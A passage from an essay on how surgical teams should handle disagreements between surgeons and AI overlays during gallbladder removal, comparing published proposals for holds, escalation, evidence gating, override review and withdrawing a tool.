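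In the bleeding variant, waiting is dangerous, so the surgeon can end the hold immediately. The formula gives the same result. If a delay were half as bad as ignoring a real danger, the threshold would be about 33%, and neither the 1.4% nor the 13% warning would reach it. Those two percentages also may not apply during bleeding.

Before clipping, though, the surgeon should press on the vessel with a swab to see whether the bleeding slows, because clipping into a pool of blood is a well-known way to injure a duct. If pressure works, there is time to look properly and the hold applies again. If it doesn't, the surgeon clips based on what they can see, and the hospital later reviews the decision without assuming that the red patch was correct.

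The rule would still fail in some cases. Surgeons can misread an X-ray of the ducts, and a small hospital may have no colleague on call at night.

### How published proposals compare

Berz lists several procedures for resolving a conflict between a doctor and an AI. In algorithmic adjudication, a standard model analyses the inputs and decides. This is fast and consistent but may ignore the patient's circumstances. A second physician can consider them, but this takes staff time and adds another subjective opinion. A hybrid procedure combines algorithmic analysis with a second medical opinion. Berz also considers deciding jointly with the patient, and protocols for oncology and emergency care that automatically send a case to human review if the AI reports low confidence or high risk.

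She leaves the choice among these to the clinical context, which is reasonable, but it means her list isn't yet a rule. It doesn't say what the surgeon should do while the second physician is on the way. In surgery that default can matter more than who makes the final decision, and a hold provides it. A worried surgeon also has to be able to start an escalation. An AI can be confidently wrong, so a rule that escalates only low-confidence or high-risk cases would miss a green zone over the main duct.

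Berz also suggests standing panels from medicine, data science, law and ethics, and extending to AI the peer review and ethics consultation that hospitals already use for disputes between professionals. A panel is far too slow for a live operation, but it could work well for choosing the warning threshold beforehand and examining disputed cases afterwards.

The SMART-OR framework gives more practical guidance for the operating room. It comes from interviews in 2023–24 with operating-room staff, including ten surgeons and six nurses, and from two small patient focus groups. They discussed GoNoGoNet, a go/no-go overlay for gallbladder removal. One surgeon described its warning as "a slow-down moment" for someone on autopilot in a routine case, which is close to a hold. The framework recommends labels worded as prompts to think, not as orders, along with on-site support for every case in the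 first two weeks and training on when to override the AI.

Its checklist includes an item for "strategies for when AI and clinical judgment diverge" but doesn't provide any. Participants also wanted to switch the overlay on and off and adjust its confidence level themselves. This could undermine a hold, because a surgeon who dislikes interruptions could avoid nearly all of them. A hospital could leave the display adjustable during dissection but fix the setting for the check before clipping.

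Other proposals from 2026 limit what an AI may claim according to the strength of its evidence. *Evidence-Graded Decision Authorization for Safe Clinical AI*, a preprint, separates three tasks: extracting the evidence, judging whether it is sufficient, and permitting a particular claim. Its experiment used 60 breast cancer cases and 1,260 answers. The rate of conclusions that the evidence didn't justify was 48.7% for an unrestricted language model, 47.7% when the model could look up documents, and 8.0% once the authorisation rules were added. The system also refused to answer in 95.0% of the cases where it should have, up from 56.9%. Another language model, calibrated by experts, did the grading, and none of the cases tested decisions during surgery, so the result is encouraging mainly for planning tools.

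Mastari (2026), in *Auditable medical AI in surgery*, proposes a similar gate for surgeons. If the AI has no suitable source for a claim, it withholds the claim and records why. The refusal is "not an instruction to halt care", and the surgeon continues as usual. The system may refuse because the evidence is weak or because the hospital has no licence to use a guideline. The surgeon must be able to tell these apart, since a missing licence has no bearing on whether the treatment is safe. Mastari founded a company in this field and presents no clinical data.

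These gates restrict the AI's claims and can work alongside a hold, which restricts the team's next step. In the clip case, Mastari would treat a marked duct as an observation from video and require a source only if the software used it to make a recommendation. The red patch could therefore trigger a hold without a supporting guideline, but advice to convert would need evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review about consent, applies the same principle in a five-level framework that requires stronger evidence and closer oversight for tools with more influence on treatment.

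### The objection to standard protocols

Pozzi and colleagues would probably be suspicious of the illustrative rule. They conclude that a standard protocol for all types of disagreement isn't desirable, because the sources of disagreement vary too much. Both sides may be right for different reasons, or both may be wrong, so a protocol that picks one side could discard useful information or lead the team to act on an error.

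This objection is strong against rules such as "follow the AI" or "the surgeon prevails", but weaker against a procedural rule that requires the team to identify the kind of disagreement before deciding. Pozzi and colleagues themselves recommend responses that include suspending judgement, gathering more evidence, repeating the diagnostic process and postponing treatment, which is roughly what a team does during a hold. They also leave more explicit criteria for dealing with disagreement to future research, so they can't be objecting to all criteria.

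Their embolism case is a fair test because they chose it to show how the simple rules fail. Dr Parker's patient is stable, so the third step doesn't apply and there is time for a short hold. The team looks for an ordinary error and might notice that the AI compared the patient with healthier people. Nobody disputes the scan, so the team promptly discusses the treatment options with the patient, and the rule doesn't determine which one they choose. Dr Parker must still give a specific reason for withholding the full dose, and the history of bleeding is one.

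The objection still partly applies to the procedural rule. Someone has to decide what counts as an emergency and how small a doubt is worth a check, and those choices will suit some patients better than others. Surgeons can also start following the steps by rote, naming any finding that comes to mind. And because the rule applies only when the surgeon and the AI disagree, it can't detect a mistake they share, which Pozzi and colleagues, citing other researchers, call "false confirmation". The hold must therefore never replace the critical view of safety, which the surgeon should obtain even when nobody objects.

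They also argue that a disagreement doesn't always have to end. This is often true in the clinic, where the surgeon can start with a cautious treatment and see how the patient responds. But in the operating room, the surgeon eventually has to do something with the duct. Without a rule, each surgeon would decide under pressure whether a warning deserved attention, and the experiments with other clinicians suggest they would often choose badly. A narrow rule for one operation and one tool seems better, provided the hospital changes it when the records show it isn't working.

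### Reviewing overrides and withdrawing a tool

A hospital can check whether the rule works by tracking disagreements between the surgeon and the AI, which are common enough to count, because bile duct injuries are too rare to rely on. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation*, a review of a different field, recommends monitoring overrides and near misses, recording whether a human caught an error before it reached the patient, and testing a system again after updates. These recommendations all apply to surgery too.

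A hospital that reviewed only overrides would miss the cases in which surgeons obeyed a false warning and abandoned a safe operation. It should therefore also review every hold, warnings that surgeons obeyed, and a random sample of operations in which everyone agreed. Reviewers should judge the decision before they learn the outcome, because once they know the duct was cut, a correct warning will seem more obvious than it was during the operation.

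The team also gets better feedback in the clip case, where it normally learns within minutes or days whether the structure was the cystic duct. In the planning variant, if the surgeon accepts the AI's advice not to operate, nobody finds out how the operation would have gone. The hospital can check the score's accuracy only on similar patients who did have surgery, and they may have been healthier.

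A surgical team can use the action threshold to judge whether a tool's warnings justify the holds they cause. If a hospital considers a hold worthwhile above a 2% chance of danger, at least about 1 in 50 disputed warnings should turn out to be real. If the true share were 2%, there would be only about a 5% chance of 150 fruitless holds in a row, so such a run would be good evidence that the holds aren't worthwhile. At 104 holds per 1,000 operations, however, it would take more than 1,400 operations to collect 150. An optimistic claim can be tested sooner. If the developer says that 13% of disputed warnings are real, 22 fruitless holds in a row would already be surprising.

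Several missed dangers of the same kind would be enough reason to withdraw the software, for example if they occurred in inflamed anatomy or after the hospital bought new cameras. A single miss isn't enough, since an AI with 90% sensitivity misses one danger in ten. Sánchez points out that staff can't check calibration and fairness at the bedside, and calls for local testing before use, separate results for each patient group, and automatic detection of changes in the data. A small hospital may need to pool its records with other hospitals to do this.

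Some problems justify switching the tool off the same day, such as an overlay that has drifted away from the tissue, a recall notice about wrong positions, or an update that nobody has tested locally. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, says that the staff who oversee a high-risk system need both the authority and the technical means to deactivate it. They should not have to wait for the manufacturer's agreement, because that could delay the shutdown.

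The hospital can take a smaller step when a problem is less serious. If an overlay raises too many false alarms to justify a hold but still helps trainees learn the anatomy, the hospital can stop using it to halt operations and keep it for teaching from recorded video.
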